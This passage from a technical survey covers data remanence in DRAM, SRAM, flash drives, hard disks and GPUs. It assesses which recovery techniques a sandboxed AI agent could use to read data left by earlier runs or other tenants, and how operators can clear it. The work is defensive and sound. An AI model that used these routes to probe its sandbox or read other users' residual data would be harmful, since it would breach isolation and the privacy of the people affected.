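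The experiment required control of both the virtual machine's firmware and the hypervisor. It also used simulated memory, which can't decay because it has no capacitors. The researchers note that other firmware may overwrite a different amount, but the 2008 study found something similar on real computers, where the firmware typically overwrote a few megabytes. Many of those machines could run a memory test at start-up that destroyed the old contents, but most let the user skip it.

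3mdeb's decay tests provide some indirect evidence about newer machines. In early trials on a virtual machine, the engineers found that firmware used some of the memory during start-up and then marked it as free. They therefore added a preliminary step in which they write the pattern, do a warm reboot, and exclude every page that changed from the actual test. This works only if most of the memory's contents survive a warm reboot.

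Some systems rely on memory contents surviving a restart. Iordache's *Ramoops oops/panic logger*, part of the Linux documentation, describes a feature that writes error logs to a reserved area of memory just before a crash, so that they are still there after the restart. With this feature turned on, a crash during one run could leave a log for the next, so an operator who wants a clean reset has to clear that area separately.

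Halderman and colleagues call loading a full operating system "very destructive" to old memory contents, so they used programs of a few kilobytes instead. The 1.2% that Latzo and colleagues measured for starting the firmware is therefore a poor guide to how much remains after a server has loaded its operating system, started its services and launched a container.

The known defenses against memory recovery after a warm reboot are to have the firmware clear the memory at every start and to lock the firmware so that nobody can boot the machine from their own device. Latzo and colleagues also list memory scrambling, but add that it hasn't proved effective. 3mdeb points out that firmware clearing protects only memory modules that stay in the machine.

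### Static memory in processors

SRAM, the memory in processor caches and registers, loses its data much faster than DRAM. Many secure systems keep encryption keys there for this reason, according to *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), a paper on smart-home devices. In *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, Skorobogatov (2002) tested the chips of the time and found that they no longer followed a rule designers had long believed, that SRAM "freezes" and holds its contents below −20 °C. Because of that belief, some security chips treat a colder temperature as a sign of tampering.

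More recent measurements show that retention depends strongly on temperature. For *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature* (2024), Hoque, Halseide and colleagues stored a black-and-white picture in 2 kilobytes of SRAM on a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. When they switched the memory off for up to 60 milliseconds at room temperature, the picture started to degrade after about 14 milliseconds and was gone after 45. At −25 °C it stayed almost perfect for 600 milliseconds.

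An SRAM cell without power still holds a little charge, which drains through its transistors. In the researchers' model, the retention time is proportional to

C × V × exp(*q*Vₜ / *ηkT*)

where C is the cell's capacitance, V the supply voltage, Vₜ the voltage at which its transistors switch on, and *T* the absolute temperature. The other symbols are the charge of an electron (*q*), Boltzmann's constant (*k*) and a factor for the transistor's construction (*η*). Because the temperature is in the exponent, moderate cooling lengthens retention a lot. The model also helps explain why chips made by older processes, whose larger transistors leak less, hold data longer. In a comparison of three chips at room temperature, the one with 250-nanometre features kept its data longest and the one with 90-nanometre features lost it first.

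The cache of a more powerful processor retained nothing. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks (2025) filled the caches of a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, and chilled it for an hour before interrupting the power for a few milliseconds. The error was 50.14% at 0 °C, 50.06% at −5 °C and 50.39% at −40 °C. The contents they read back closely resembled the cache's normal startup pattern, which confirms that the stored data was gone. The large differences between the two chips may explain why this result seems to contradict the microcontroller finding, since a denser processor would be expected to leak faster. Server processors are closer in density to the Raspberry Pi's, but neither study tested one.

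Mahmod and Hicks recovered data from caches and registers by powering that part of the chip from an external source during the restart. The memory never lost power, so this is not remanence in the usual sense. The method requires physical access to the circuit board. Hardware that clears SRAM at start-up would prevent this kind of recovery, but they found it uncommon on the devices they examined. Firmware often marks a cache as empty without erasing it. The old contents then stay in the cells, where only software with the processor's highest privileges can read them.

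A much slower effect can also occur in SRAM, where a cell that holds the same value for a long time wears unevenly, biasing the value it takes when next switched on. Tisha, Odom and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Secrets*, stored an image in SRAM chips and aged them with heat. They then heated the chips to 100 °C for 12 more hours to estimate how the cells had behaved when new. The comparison recovered about 21% of the image from one segment of a chip and 99% from 32 copies.

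This imprint survives a power cycle, but it is mainly a concern for discarded hardware that held fixed data, such as firmware or a permanent key, for much of its life. A cache's contents change constantly, so a single run would leave hardly any imprint there. Halderman and colleagues mention an old precaution against such wear, which is to avoid keeping a key in the same place for more than several minutes.

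### What software in a sandbox could not reproduce

A sandboxed program cannot reproduce the measurements that depend on cooling chips, moving modules, supplying outside power or heating old hardware, because these require equipment and physical access to the machine. It could not carry out the power-loss tests either, even if it managed to switch the machine off, because it would stop running too and could not control what runs first when the power returns. The next sandbox would then receive only zeroed pages.

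3mdeb's engineers ran their test without an operating system because an operating system's memory isolation would have interfered. An agent in a container always runs under that isolation.

The warm-reboot experiments come closest to what software could do alone, because nobody has to touch the hardware. Recovering data this way still requires controlling the first code that runs after the restart or reading physical memory directly. An agent in an ordinary container can do neither, but one that administers its own virtual machine may be able to do both within that machine, which matters if the operator reboots it between runs instead of replacing it. Rented boards with field-programmable gate arrays (chips whose circuits the customer configures) need separate tests because a customer's design may control the attached DRAM directly.

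## Laboratory measurements of flash drives and magnetic disks after erasure

Flash drives and magnetic disks keep their data through a power cycle that would empty main memory, and only erasing or overwriting removes it. Most laboratory researchers have tested whether old data still physically exists after that, by removing a drive's chips or examining a disk under a microscope. A program can't do either and can only request the contents of an address, so a sandboxed model could recover old data only if the drive returned it.

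### How a flash drive rewrites a file

The amount of charge in a flash cell determines the voltage at which its transistor switches on. In the simplest chips, an empty cell reads as 1 and a charged cell as 0. Writing adds charge, so it can turn ones into zeros but not the reverse. To get the ones back, the chip has to erase a whole block, because it applies the erasing voltage to the silicon under all of the block's cells. The chips in Wei, Grupp and colleagues' *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011) had 64 to 256 pages per block. Kim, Park and colleagues' *Evanesco* (2020) mentions newer blocks of 576 pages.

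Changing one page in place would therefore mean copying all the other pages out of the block, erasing it and writing everything back. That is slow, and it wears out the chip. A chip that stores three bits per cell tolerates only about 1,000 rounds of writing and erasing. That is why the flash translation layer uses a fresh page instead. It keeps a map that links each logical address, the kind the computer uses, to a physical page. Here is a simplified version of an example from Kim and colleagues, for a file that fits on one page:

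1. The file contains version A. The map links logical address 0 to physical page 0, which holds A.
2. A program overwrites the file with version B. Physical page 0 isn't blank, so the flash translation layer writes B to physical page 3.
3. It changes the map to link logical address 0 to physical page 3, and marks physical page 0 as invalid.
4. When the computer next reads logical address 0, the drive returns B. Physical page 0 still holds A, but no logical address leads there.

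The computer sees one copy of the file, while the chips hold two.

Version A stays on the drive until blank pages run short and garbage collection reaches its block. The drive then copies any valid pages in that block to another block and erases the old one. Between these two steps, the valid pages exist in both blocks, so even an unchanged file can have stale copies. The computer can't choose which block the drive erases, or when.

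Drives also contain spare capacity, so they have blank pages to write to even when they look full. The drives that Wei and colleagues tested had 6 to 25% more physical flash than advertised. On a drive sold as 100 gigabytes, that would be 6 to 25 gigabytes with no logical address at any moment, and which pages are spare keeps changing.

A drive can hold many stale copies of the same file. When Wei and colleagues wrote 1,000 small files to a drive and searched its chips, they found up to 16 stale copies of some files. Kim and colleagues tracked stale pages on an emulated 16-gigabyte drive. For each file, they divided the largest number of stale pages it ever had by the largest number of valid ones. Under a database workload, this ratio averaged 3.2 for files whose contents changed, and the highest was 7.8. These files had at least one stale page for almost the whole test, in which the database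 wrote about four times the drive's capacity. On a mostly idle drive, writing that much could take months.

Deleting a file changes the file system's records but doesn't signal to the drive that the contents are no longer needed. The TRIM command does. The flash translation layer then removes the trimmed addresses from its map and marks their pages invalid, so garbage collection doesn't copy them. TRIM is meant to save time and wear. It doesn't guarantee that the drive will erase the data by any particular time, and Wei and colleagues note that it has no reliable effect on security.

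TRIM can still help against a reader limited to software, because the drive's address map no longer points to the old page. An operator who relies on this should check what the drive returns when software reads a trimmed address.

### Reading the chips after each erasure method

Wei and colleagues collected 12 flash drives, three of them USB devices. They filled each drive with a recognizable pattern that included sequence numbers and checksums, then applied an erasure method. Afterward they took the drive apart and read its chips directly, bypassing the flash translation layer. Their equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

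The tests checked for digital sanitization, which means that no digital method can recover the data, including undocumented commands or altered firmware. Logical sanitization is a weaker standard, which requires only that the drive's standard commands can't recover the data. A sandboxed program without control of the firmware could recover data only if logical sanitization had failed too.

Many drives have a built-in command that tells the firmware to erase everything. The results were mixed:

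| Result of the built-in erase command | Drives |
|---|---|
| Erased all the data | 4 |
| Reported success but left all the data in place | 1 |
| Worked only if the firmware had recently restarted; otherwise erased just the first address and reported failure | 2 |
| Could not be checked, because the drive encrypts its data | 1 |
| Command not supported | 4 |

Elsewhere the paper lists three of the four successful drives as encrypting their data too. Their chips were presumably blank after erasure, which testers can confirm even if they can't read encrypted data.

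The drive that falsely reported success is the most important case for a sandbox. Its file system still worked after the supposed erasure, so anyone with ordinary administrator access to the drive could have opened the old files. An operator who trusted the success message and gave the drive to the next run would have given that run all the old data. If the operator had first created a new file system, a program in a container would have seen only the new files, but one with direct device access could still have read most of the old blocks. The operator could have detected the failure without special equipment by reading the drive back after erasing it.

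Wei and colleagues also tested overwriting the whole visible drive on the eight drives that didn't encrypt. One pass erased one drive and two passes erased six, but the last still held about 1% of its data, or 1 gigabyte, after 20 passes. In a separate test, a commercial tool following a four-pass US military standard left one 88-byte pattern on a drive that had received its original data in random order. On four of the drives, a single pass in random order would have taken between 58 and 140 hours.

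The second pass is needed because the first overwrites every visible address but can leave some old pages in the drive's spare capacity. A program using the normal interface can't request those pages, so one complete pass is nearly as effective as two for separating one run from another.

### Overwriting single files

Erasing one file while keeping the rest of the drive proved much harder. Wei and colleagues put several 1-gigabyte files on a drive, overwrote each by a different published method, and then searched the chips. They repeated the experiment three times with the methods in different orders. This table gives a selection of the results:

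| Method | Share recovered from solid-state drives | Share recovered from USB drives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
| Gutmann's 35 passes | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |
| US Department of Defense, 7 passes | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| British government standard, baseline version | 6.3–58.3% | 0.6% |
| Pseudorandom data | 6.16–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Secure deletion in Mac OS X | 67.0% | 9.8% |

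No method worked every time. The paper's summary figure for solid-state drives, 4% to 75% of the contents remaining, matches the range of each method's worst result. Some individual results were far lower, but they may understate how much data the methods missed, because the next method used on the same drive could have overwritten what the previous one left.

Overwriting a drive's free space after deleting files also failed to erase the deleted data. After 100 rounds of overwriting, the researchers still recovered 79 to 87% of it from a solid-state drive and 53 to 64% from a USB drive. Rearranging the remaining files first made almost no difference. The researchers also tested a degausser, a powerful magnet for erasing hard disks. Flash doesn't store data magnetically, so they hoped only that the magnet would damage the circuits, but all the data on the seven chips they exposed to it survived.

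These figures are poor evidence about what a sandboxed model could read. If the file system writes new data to a file's existing logical addresses, the drive returns only the new data, even if the chips still hold old copies. Some file systems write changed data to new addresses instead, so an administrator may still be able to read the old data at the old addresses. An administrator may also be able to read data from files deleted in the ordinary way without TRIM. Giving each run a blank virtual disk avoids both problems.

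### How far the results apply to current drives

The solid-state drives in the 2011 study held between 30 and 120 gigabytes, according to *SAFE*, a companion report by Swanson and Wei (2011). None supported a newer command designed to erase every block containing user data, including spare blocks, because the standard that defined it was still a draft. Many current servers use NVMe drives, which have a different interface and their own erase commands. None of the flash experiments described here used an NVMe drive, so the share of faulty erase commands in 2011 is a poor guide to how often such commands fail today. The researchers didn't name the products, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Study reveals best ways to secure data in SSDs*, so outsiders can't check whether the manufacturers fixed the faults.

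The mechanism behind the stale copies has changed less. In 2020, Kim and colleagues described the same practice of writing to fresh pages, and flash still can't turn zeros back into ones without erasing a block. We should therefore expect a current drive to contain stale copies, even if its erase command works perfectly.

Encryption makes erasure harder to check. One drive in the study finished its built-in erase in 0.8 seconds, apparently by destroying its encryption key, while the four that erased their chips took between 8 and 56 seconds. Swanson and Wei point out that an outsider needs detailed knowledge of the controller chip and its firmware to tell whether the key is gone. They propose destroying the key first and then erasing every block, so that anyone who removes the chips can confirm they are blank.

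### Attempts to destroy a single page

Flash drives can't erase one page at a time, so Wei and colleagues proposed making a single stale page unreadable by scrubbing it, which turns all its remaining ones into zeros. Scrubbing doesn't require erasing the whole block because it only adds charge.

Scrubbing worked without errors on chips that store one bit per cell. On chips with two bits per cell, scrubbing a page always corrupted a partner page that shared the same cells, so the drive would have to move or scrub that page too. Of nine such chips, three showed no errors in the block's other pages, five developed them after 2 to 46 scrubs, and one had errors before any scrubbing.

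Kim and colleagues tested a gentler variant meant to spare the other pages in the same cells. On two-bit chips, 7.4% of those pages had more errors afterward than the drive could correct. On three-bit chips, destroying two of the three pages always made the third unreadable. The chips had already been erased about as many times as they are expected to tolerate, so less worn chips might do better, but a drive has to work reliably until the end of its life.

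Scrubbing can also leave a trace of the original data. Hasan and Ray (2020), in *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage*, explain that charged cells slowly lose charge. If a page is months old when the drive scrubs it, its original zeros hold slightly less charge than the new ones. All the cells now read as zero, but the difference in charge shows which were zeros before.

Hasan and Ray stored a black-and-white picture on one-bit-per-cell chips, baked the chips at 120 °C for three hours to simulate ageing, and scrubbed the pages. They tried to recover the picture with equipment connected directly to the chips. They got 77.54% of the bits right on a Toshiba chip and 53.72% on a Micron chip. Guessing would get about 50% right if the picture had equal numbers of black and white pixels. They recovered nothing from two other chips but attributed this to the limits of their equipment,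 so the result doesn't show that those chips are safe.

By the formula used earlier for main memory, 77.54% accuracy leaves about 0.23 bits of information per stored bit and gives a character of text a 13% chance of being recovered intact. At 53.72% accuracy, those figures drop to 0.004 bits and 0.7%. The picture from the Toshiba chip was recognizable, but text with the same error rate would be mostly illegible.

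They propose giving the new zeros only as much charge as the old ones have left. In their test, this made the recovered picture hard to recognize. To do this, the drive needs data on each page's age and how quickly its cells leak, a problem they left for future work. Erasing the whole block removes the charge itself and comes closer to destroying the trace.

*Evanesco* proposes two new chip commands, one to lock a page and one to lock a block, that block access to stale data without changing it. A locked page returns only zeros, even to someone who has removed the chip and bypassed the drive's firmware. The only way to unlock it is to erase its block, which also destroys the data. Spare cells beside each page store its lock.

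Kim and colleagues tested the locking on 160 chips with three bits per cell and found no harm to other data. An emulated drive that used the locking handled on average 2.9 times as many operations per second as it did with methods that overwrite the page, with 62% fewer block erasures. The data remains in the cells until the block is erased, so the protection depends on the chip enforcing its locks. The researchers assumed that an attacker couldn't read the cells directly with an electron microscope, which they considered very difficult with modern chips.

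Scrubbing and locking make little difference to what a sandboxed model could recover. Reading the charge left in scrubbed cells requires direct control of the chip, and the stale pages that *Evanesco* would lock are already outside the map the drive uses to answer requests.

### The dispute over overwritten magnetic data

A hard disk generally writes new data directly over the old, so it doesn't produce stale copies the way a flash drive does. Researchers have disagreed about whether the old magnetization leaves a detectable trace after overwriting.

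Peter Gutmann suggested in a 1996 paper that overwritten data might be recoverable from magnetic disks. A one written over a zero might produce a signal of about 0.95, and a one written over a one 1.05. A disk drive reads both as one, but a sufficiently sensitive instrument might detect the difference, which would reveal the earlier bit. The paper described 35 overwriting passes to cover the many ways disks had encoded data over the previous decades. Software makers later sold the full sequence as a general method for secure deletion.

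Daniel Feenberg of the National Bureau of Economic Research reviewed the references that Gutmann cited. In *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?*, first written in 2003, he reports that two of them contained microscope pictures of overwritten bits. One picture showed six bits and the other eight, and even these weren't completely clear. The pictures came from work on improving disk read-write heads, and he found no source in which anyone had recovered actual data. He cites an estimate that scanning a single platter would take more than a year. Microscope images also don't show the order in which the magnetic traces were made, so anything written before the target data interferes as well.

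Wright, Kleiman and Sundhar tested the idea in 2008 with a magnetic force microscope, which maps the magnetic forces across a surface. SANS's *Overwriting Hard Drive Data*, a summary by Wright, describes tests on 17 models of hard disk, from an old 1-gigabyte drive to models from 2006. The researchers used unused drives, newly formatted drives, and drives overwritten 32 times to imitate normal use. They wrote five patterns for each kind of drive and tested each of the 15 combinations five times with 1,024 bits, which gave 76,800 readings.

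According to Wright, the best reading after a single overwrite identified the earlier bit a little over 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. He puts the chance of getting all eight bits of a character right at about 0.9%, against 0.4% for guessing. If the errors are independent, the chance of recovering a particular four-letter word at 56% accuracy is about one in 114 million. The researchers also had an advantage over a real investigator, because they knew what they had originally written.

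Some other patterns gave results as low as 36.08%, which Wright describes as worse than tossing a coin. That doesn't prove the data is gone because, as with flipped bits in main memory, someone who knew that a method was wrong 64% of the time could reverse its answers. Even then, a character would have less than a 3% chance of being recovered intact, and the person recovering it would have to know in advance which results to reverse. The summary is also inconsistent in places, since it mentions a "good chance of recovery for any individual bit" although its best result is only slightly above chance. Its conclusion about useful amounts of text is much stronger than its figures for single bits.

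Gutmann rejected how people used his paper. In *Epilogue*, a note he added later, he compared the 35 passes to a "voodoo incantation" and called the full sequence pointless for any drive, because each drive needs only the passes meant for its own encoding. For modern drives, he recommended a few passes of random data. In a later version of the note, quoted in the mailing-list post *Ex-CIA Joshua Schulte Describes His Data/Crypto Hiding Prowess*, he wrote that anyone was unlikely to recover anything from a recent drive, "except perhaps a single level" of earlier data. Crawford (2021) reports that by 2011 Gutmann accepted a single overwrite as sufficient, as US federal guidance had since 2006.

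Some practitioners disagree, at least about older disks. On a forensics forum, PaulSanderson wrote that he had recovered overwritten data from older drives and thought small fragments might still be recoverable from modern ones, though he wasn't sure. He gave no measurements that others could check. Forensics Wiki's *Recovering Overwritten Data* notes that modern drives vary a lot, even from one unit to the next, which makes it doubtful that one technique would work widely. Wei and colleagues, who had worked with several government agencies, knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from an overwritten hard disk, but said there might have been secret ones.

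The public evidence therefore strongly suggests that a single overwrite is enough to prevent recovery, though it can't rule out that an intelligence agency has a better recovery method. This hardly matters for a sandboxed model, because any trace would be in small variations of a signal that the drive converts to ones and zeros before the computer receives anything.

A model with administrator access is much more likely to find sectors that nobody overwrote. Besides free space, Feenberg mentions copies of deleted files in temporary folders and in swap files, which hold data moved out of main memory. He found that when recovery companies advertise that they can restore "overwritten files", they generally mean files whose names have been overwritten but whose contents remain. Wright credits the computer scientist Fred Cohen with observing that modern drives are so large that ordinary use never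 overwrites many of their sectors. An operator who reuses a hard disk can erase all of these remnants by overwriting every visible address once. This may miss sectors the drive has retired as faulty, but ordinary read requests no longer reach those.

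## Experiments on graphics processors used by one program after another

The experiments on GPUs are closer to a sandboxed model's situation than those on memory chips or drives. AI models can leave text from their inputs and outputs on GPUs, and in most of the experiments an ordinary program read the leftover data without administrator rights or special equipment.

The results matter for an agent whose sandbox has a GPU that earlier runs or other tenants have used. An operator might provide one so that the agent can train a small model, for example. Many sandboxes have no GPU, and the GPUs that run the model itself are usually in different machines from the sandbox where it executes code.

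### Three kinds of memory and who clears them

A program sends work to a GPU as a series of short jobs, such as one matrix multiplication. (Programmers call these jobs kernels, but they have nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.) Each job runs as many parallel threads, spread over the GPU's compute units. It uses three main kinds of memory:

- Global memory is by far the largest, with gigabytes of space. Every thread can use it, and its contents stay in place from one job to the next until the program releases them.
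- Local memory is a scratch area of a few dozen kilobytes inside each compute unit, for data that a group of threads needs repeatedly. NVIDIA calls it shared memory.
- Registers hold the values that a single thread is working on. If a job needs more registers than the GPU has, the extra values go into global memory.

On a GPU, the driver has to keep programs apart. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) found no official information on whether NVIDIA's driver zeroed memory after a program released it, and they couldn't check because the driver's code was secret. They suspected that GPU makers had accepted weaker security in return for speed.

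Programmers can make each job clear its own memory before it ends. But Di Pietro and colleagues point out that programmers usually want the fastest possible code, and many use high-level tools that hide the individual jobs from them. Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues add in *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) that users couldn't erase some areas of GPU memory, including those that held a program's code and constants.

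Clearing memory can be fast. In Di Pietro and colleagues' tests, clearing local memory added an average of 0.27 milliseconds to a simple job on one card and 1.66 milliseconds on another, however much they cleared. The time needed to clear global memory grew with the amount cleared, which is a bigger problem for programs that use gigabytes of it.

### Data left by programs that had ended

Di Pietro and colleagues tested two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla made for scientific computing and a GeForce made for home computers. One program filled part of the global memory with known values and ended. When a second program then allocated the same amount of memory, it could read all the values intact. When it allocated a different amount, it could read only some of them.

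In a more realistic test, the researchers ran an encryption program repeatedly while another program searched the memory 100 times for its text and key. They repeated this 50 times on each card. On average, 30% of the searches on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla found the whole text or part of the key. The researchers already knew the text and key, so these figures measure how often the data was there, not how easily a stranger would have recognized it.

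Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, used an unprivileged account to recover images from AMD and NVIDIA cards without knowing what the images showed. In their first test, a small program loaded 29 photographs and exited without clearing its memory. The researchers recovered all 29 at each of five sizes, down to 64 by 48 pixels. When they added so much noise that a person could barely recognize the photographs, they still recovered 23.

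They then opened and closed four popular programs. After they viewed a Gmail inbox in Google Chrome, the GPU's memory contained 113 images, mostly fragments of the page. Some showed the user's email address, the names of senders and the beginnings of subject lines. Online banking pages left account balances and a card number. Adobe Reader left lines of text and pieces of figures, including some from pages that weren't on the screen. The image editor GIMP left almost the whole picture or nothing, depending on which filter the researchers applied. Matlab, a program for scientific computing, left a picture in pieces large enough to put back together.

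The first test also recovered images that the small program had never loaded, 18 of them at full size. Zhou and colleagues suspected that other programs had displayed these at the same time. Someone who didn't know which photographs to expect would have had trouble telling these images from the small program's own, and a model would have the same trouble working out which run an image came from. In all these tests, the reading program was already running when the other one closed, and it copied the memory immediately. A model that starts only after a reset could not do this.

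*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) reviews this older research, including a similar flaw in Intel's built-in GPUs, and concludes that many of the flaws "have been patched in recent years". The usual fix is to zero memory before another program receives it. The survey gives reason to expect less leakage from current hardware, but that hardware still needs testing because the survey doesn't list which products have the fix.

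Leaks from global memory haven't disappeared entirely. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, a security bulletin first published in February 2025, describes a flaw in the Linux drivers for the company's GPUs. The flaw let a program run from an ordinary user account read what another program had left in global memory. The Linux kernel has included a fix since version 6.10, and AMD updated its own drivers for consumer and workstation cards in May 2025. AMD doesn't believe the flaw affected products using ROCm, its software for general computing on GPUs. AMD's data-center accelerators, which run large AI models, were therefore probably safe.

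### Which resets cleared GPU memory

Like main memory, a GPU's global memory can keep its contents as long as it has power, so the effect of a reset depends on what the reset includes. Maurice and colleagues tested this in 2014 on NVIDIA hardware, and Mittal and colleagues summarize the results. One program wrote known strings to global memory. The researchers then switched users or reset the system in one of several ways, and a second program searched for the strings using NVIDIA's standard software.

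| Between writing and reading | Error correction on | Error correction off |
|---|---|---|
| Change of user | Data readable | Data readable |
| Warm reboot | Nothing found | Data readable |
| Reset of the GPU alone | Nothing found | Data readable |
| New virtual machine in place of the old one | Nothing found | Data readable |
| Power cycle | Nothing found | Nothing found |

Error correction erased the data only as a side effect, probably for the same reason as in a server's main memory.

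The most relevant case for a sandbox is when one user follows another. Discarding a container doesn't restart the machine or the GPU, and without a restart, error correction didn't help. The data stayed readable as long as the driver remained loaded between the two users. Only a power cycle made the data unreadable in every case. The survey also describes a study by Bellekens and colleagues, who likewise found that resetting the GPU didn't prevent leaks but a power cycle did.

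Zhou and colleagues got a similar result with virtual machines. A cloud provider often assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine at a time, and the GPU stays on when that machine shuts down and another replaces it. On the researchers' own test system, one virtual machine loaded the 29 photographs and shut down, and the next recovered 25 of them completely and two in part. Restarting the physical machine would have reset the GPU's memory.

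This GPU experiment is the one that most closely resembles a later run reading an earlier run's data, because the first virtual machine had finished before the second one started. But the researchers used a single consumer card that is now more than a decade old. They had also prepared its memory before loading the photographs, which a later run couldn't do.

The evidence from commercial clouds is weaker. Mittal and colleagues say in their survey that Maurice and colleagues got similar results in the cloud and on their own virtual machines. However, their table lists replacing one virtual machine with another as not applicable in the cloud, because nobody could guarantee that the next machine would run on the same hardware.

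Maurice and colleagues also tried a method that required administrator rights and read GPU memory without first requesting any. It worked on a physical machine after a warm reboot or GPU reset, but not in a virtual machine or in the cloud. This method bypasses any zeroing done when a program requests memory, because it makes no request. Mittal and colleagues therefore consider it better to erase memory when a program releases it.

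### Reading local memory during a live session

Data in local memory and registers is usually short-lived, because the next job that uses the same space writes over it. On the two NVIDIA cards in *CUDA Leaks*, a second program could read everything the first had put in local memory, but only while the first was still running. NVIDIA's software zeroed local memory before the first program ended. On the GeForce, the second program could also read parts of global memory that the first was still using, because of a fault in how the system handled extra registers. Di Pietro and colleagues also tried to change that data, but failed.

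*LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that a leak from local memory could reveal information about a language model. The company tested 11 devices from seven makers. One program repeatedly wrote a known value to local memory while another looked for it. The second program found the value on devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but read only zeros on the tested devices from NVIDIA, Intel and Imagination. It found other data on Arm devices, but Arm examined the results and concluded that they didn't come from a leak.

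Larger GPUs leak more. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, about 5.5 megabytes in total, and Trail of Bits could read that much each time its program ran a job. With a 7-billion-parameter language model running on the card, the leak added up to about 181 megabytes per query, or about 5.5 megabytes for each of the model's roughly 33 layers. Roughly half of the data was the model's parameters, not the conversation.

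This was enough for another program on the same GPU to reconstruct the model's response. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), a paper version of the same report, describes the reconstruction as having "high precision". But words were sometimes missing or repeated, and the program occasionally replaced a word with a related one, such as the name of a different technology company.

Two features of the demonstration made the task easier. The model was public, so the listener could get a full copy of its parameters. The researchers had also replaced one operation in the model's software with their own version, which made more standard use of local memory. They write that a more complex method would have worked without the change, but they didn't demonstrate that method.

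The listener also had to share the GPU with a live session, which is very different from reading a finished run after a reset. After the session, local memory would hold at most 5.5 megabytes from the last few jobs, and new jobs would soon overwrite it. The data might stay longer on an idle GPU, and CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, mentions data from an earlier application as a risk. Even then, a later run might get a fragment but could not follow the whole conversation.

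The finding is more worrying for operators who run several sandboxes on one GPU at the same time. Trail of Bits observed the leak on Linux servers with several users, including between Docker containers. It thought many cloud systems were probably safe, because providers tend to give each customer a whole GPU or a physically separate part of one, but it found too little documentation to be sure.

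Even a GPU that clears all its memory can leak information about a running program through a side channel, an indirect effect on hardware that two programs share. In *SLAC* (2026), a program on the main processor of an Apple M1 chip observed how a language model on the GPU affected a cache that both processors use. In tests on two small models, it recovered keywords from the input with up to 94.8% accuracy and pieces of the output with up to 88.9%. The attack works only while the model is running, so it doesn't recover residue of earlier runs.

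### The makers' fixes

The makers' responses to LeftoverLocals varied. Except for AMD's, the entries in this table date from early 2024.

| Maker | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak observed | Optional clearing mode from May 2024 |
| Apple | Leak observed | Fixed in A17 and M3 processors; still present on a MacBook Air with an M2 |
| Qualcomm | Leak observed | Firmware update for some devices |
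| Imagination | Leak observed by Google on some devices | Fixed in a December 2023 driver release |
| NVIDIA | No leak observed | Confirmed that its devices weren't affected |
| Arm | No leak, according to Arm | Confirmed that its devices weren't affected |
| Intel | No leak observed | No reply |

Trail of Bits suggested that NVIDIA's devices may have passed because researchers had already found leaks on earlier ones.

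AMD's fix, described in *GPU Memory Leaks*, is a mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. The mode is off unless an administrator turns it on, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that several programs would otherwise share. Among AMD's data-center products, the MI300X accelerator got protection between virtual machines in May 2024, and the older MI210 got it in June 2025.

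*AMDGPU Process Isolation*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes what appears to be the same feature in the Linux driver. The driver lets only one program use the GPU at a time and clears local memory and registers between jobs. An administrator can also trigger the clearing by hand, for example when a user logs out, and an operator could do the same when resetting a sandbox. The page doesn't mention clearing global memory, so the operator would need to protect that separately.

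Leftover data has to be cleared before any other program's job can start. Trail of Bits found that one set of drivers for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory, but as a separate job, so another program could run before the clearing job started. Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation* quotes an AMD engineer's warning that uncleared data from an earlier workload could also lead to "incorrect computation results" in a later one.

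AMD recommends the same mode to protect against leftover data in registers. *Whispering Pixels* (2024) reported this problem on products from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, so NVIDIA's clean result for local memory doesn't extend to all memory on its GPUs. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes the risk for the company's own products, and AMD was still adding fixes for some processors in February 2026. AMD (2025) also reported a low-severity flaw that could expose leftover data from the driver for a trusted execution environment, a protected area for sensitive code.

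NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have a confidential computing mode, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the software that controls the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of this mode, reports that it erases sensitive data from GPU memory before the GPU is used again. Parts of NVIDIA's software are secret, so the researchers had to speculate about some of the design. Their description also doesn't establish what happens to the memory when the mode is off.

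Operators can also divide one GPU among several tenants. Wang and Oswald describe an NVIDIA feature called Multi-Instance GPU, which gives each part its own memory, cache and computing units. Multi-Process Service lets several programs run at once without fully separating their memory addresses, so it is unsuitable for tenants who don't trust one another. Dividing the GPU helps when tenants use it at the same time, but if they use the same part in turn, that part's memory still has to be cleared between them.

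### Prompts kept by the server software

Clearing a GPU completely doesn't guarantee that a conversation is gone, because the software running the model may keep a copy in main memory. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers sent a prompt containing unique markers to Qwen3.5-9B, a language model running partly on a GPU. A snapshot of main memory contained nine markers right after the request, and all nine were still there after ten idle seconds. After shutting down the server program, the researchers found no markers in the areas they examined.

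Taking such a snapshot normally requires administrator rights, so a program in a container couldn't do it. The result is still a good reason to shut down the server program between runs that need to be kept separate. The text may still have been on the machine, because the researchers examined only memory associated with the server program, and released pages can keep their old contents for days.

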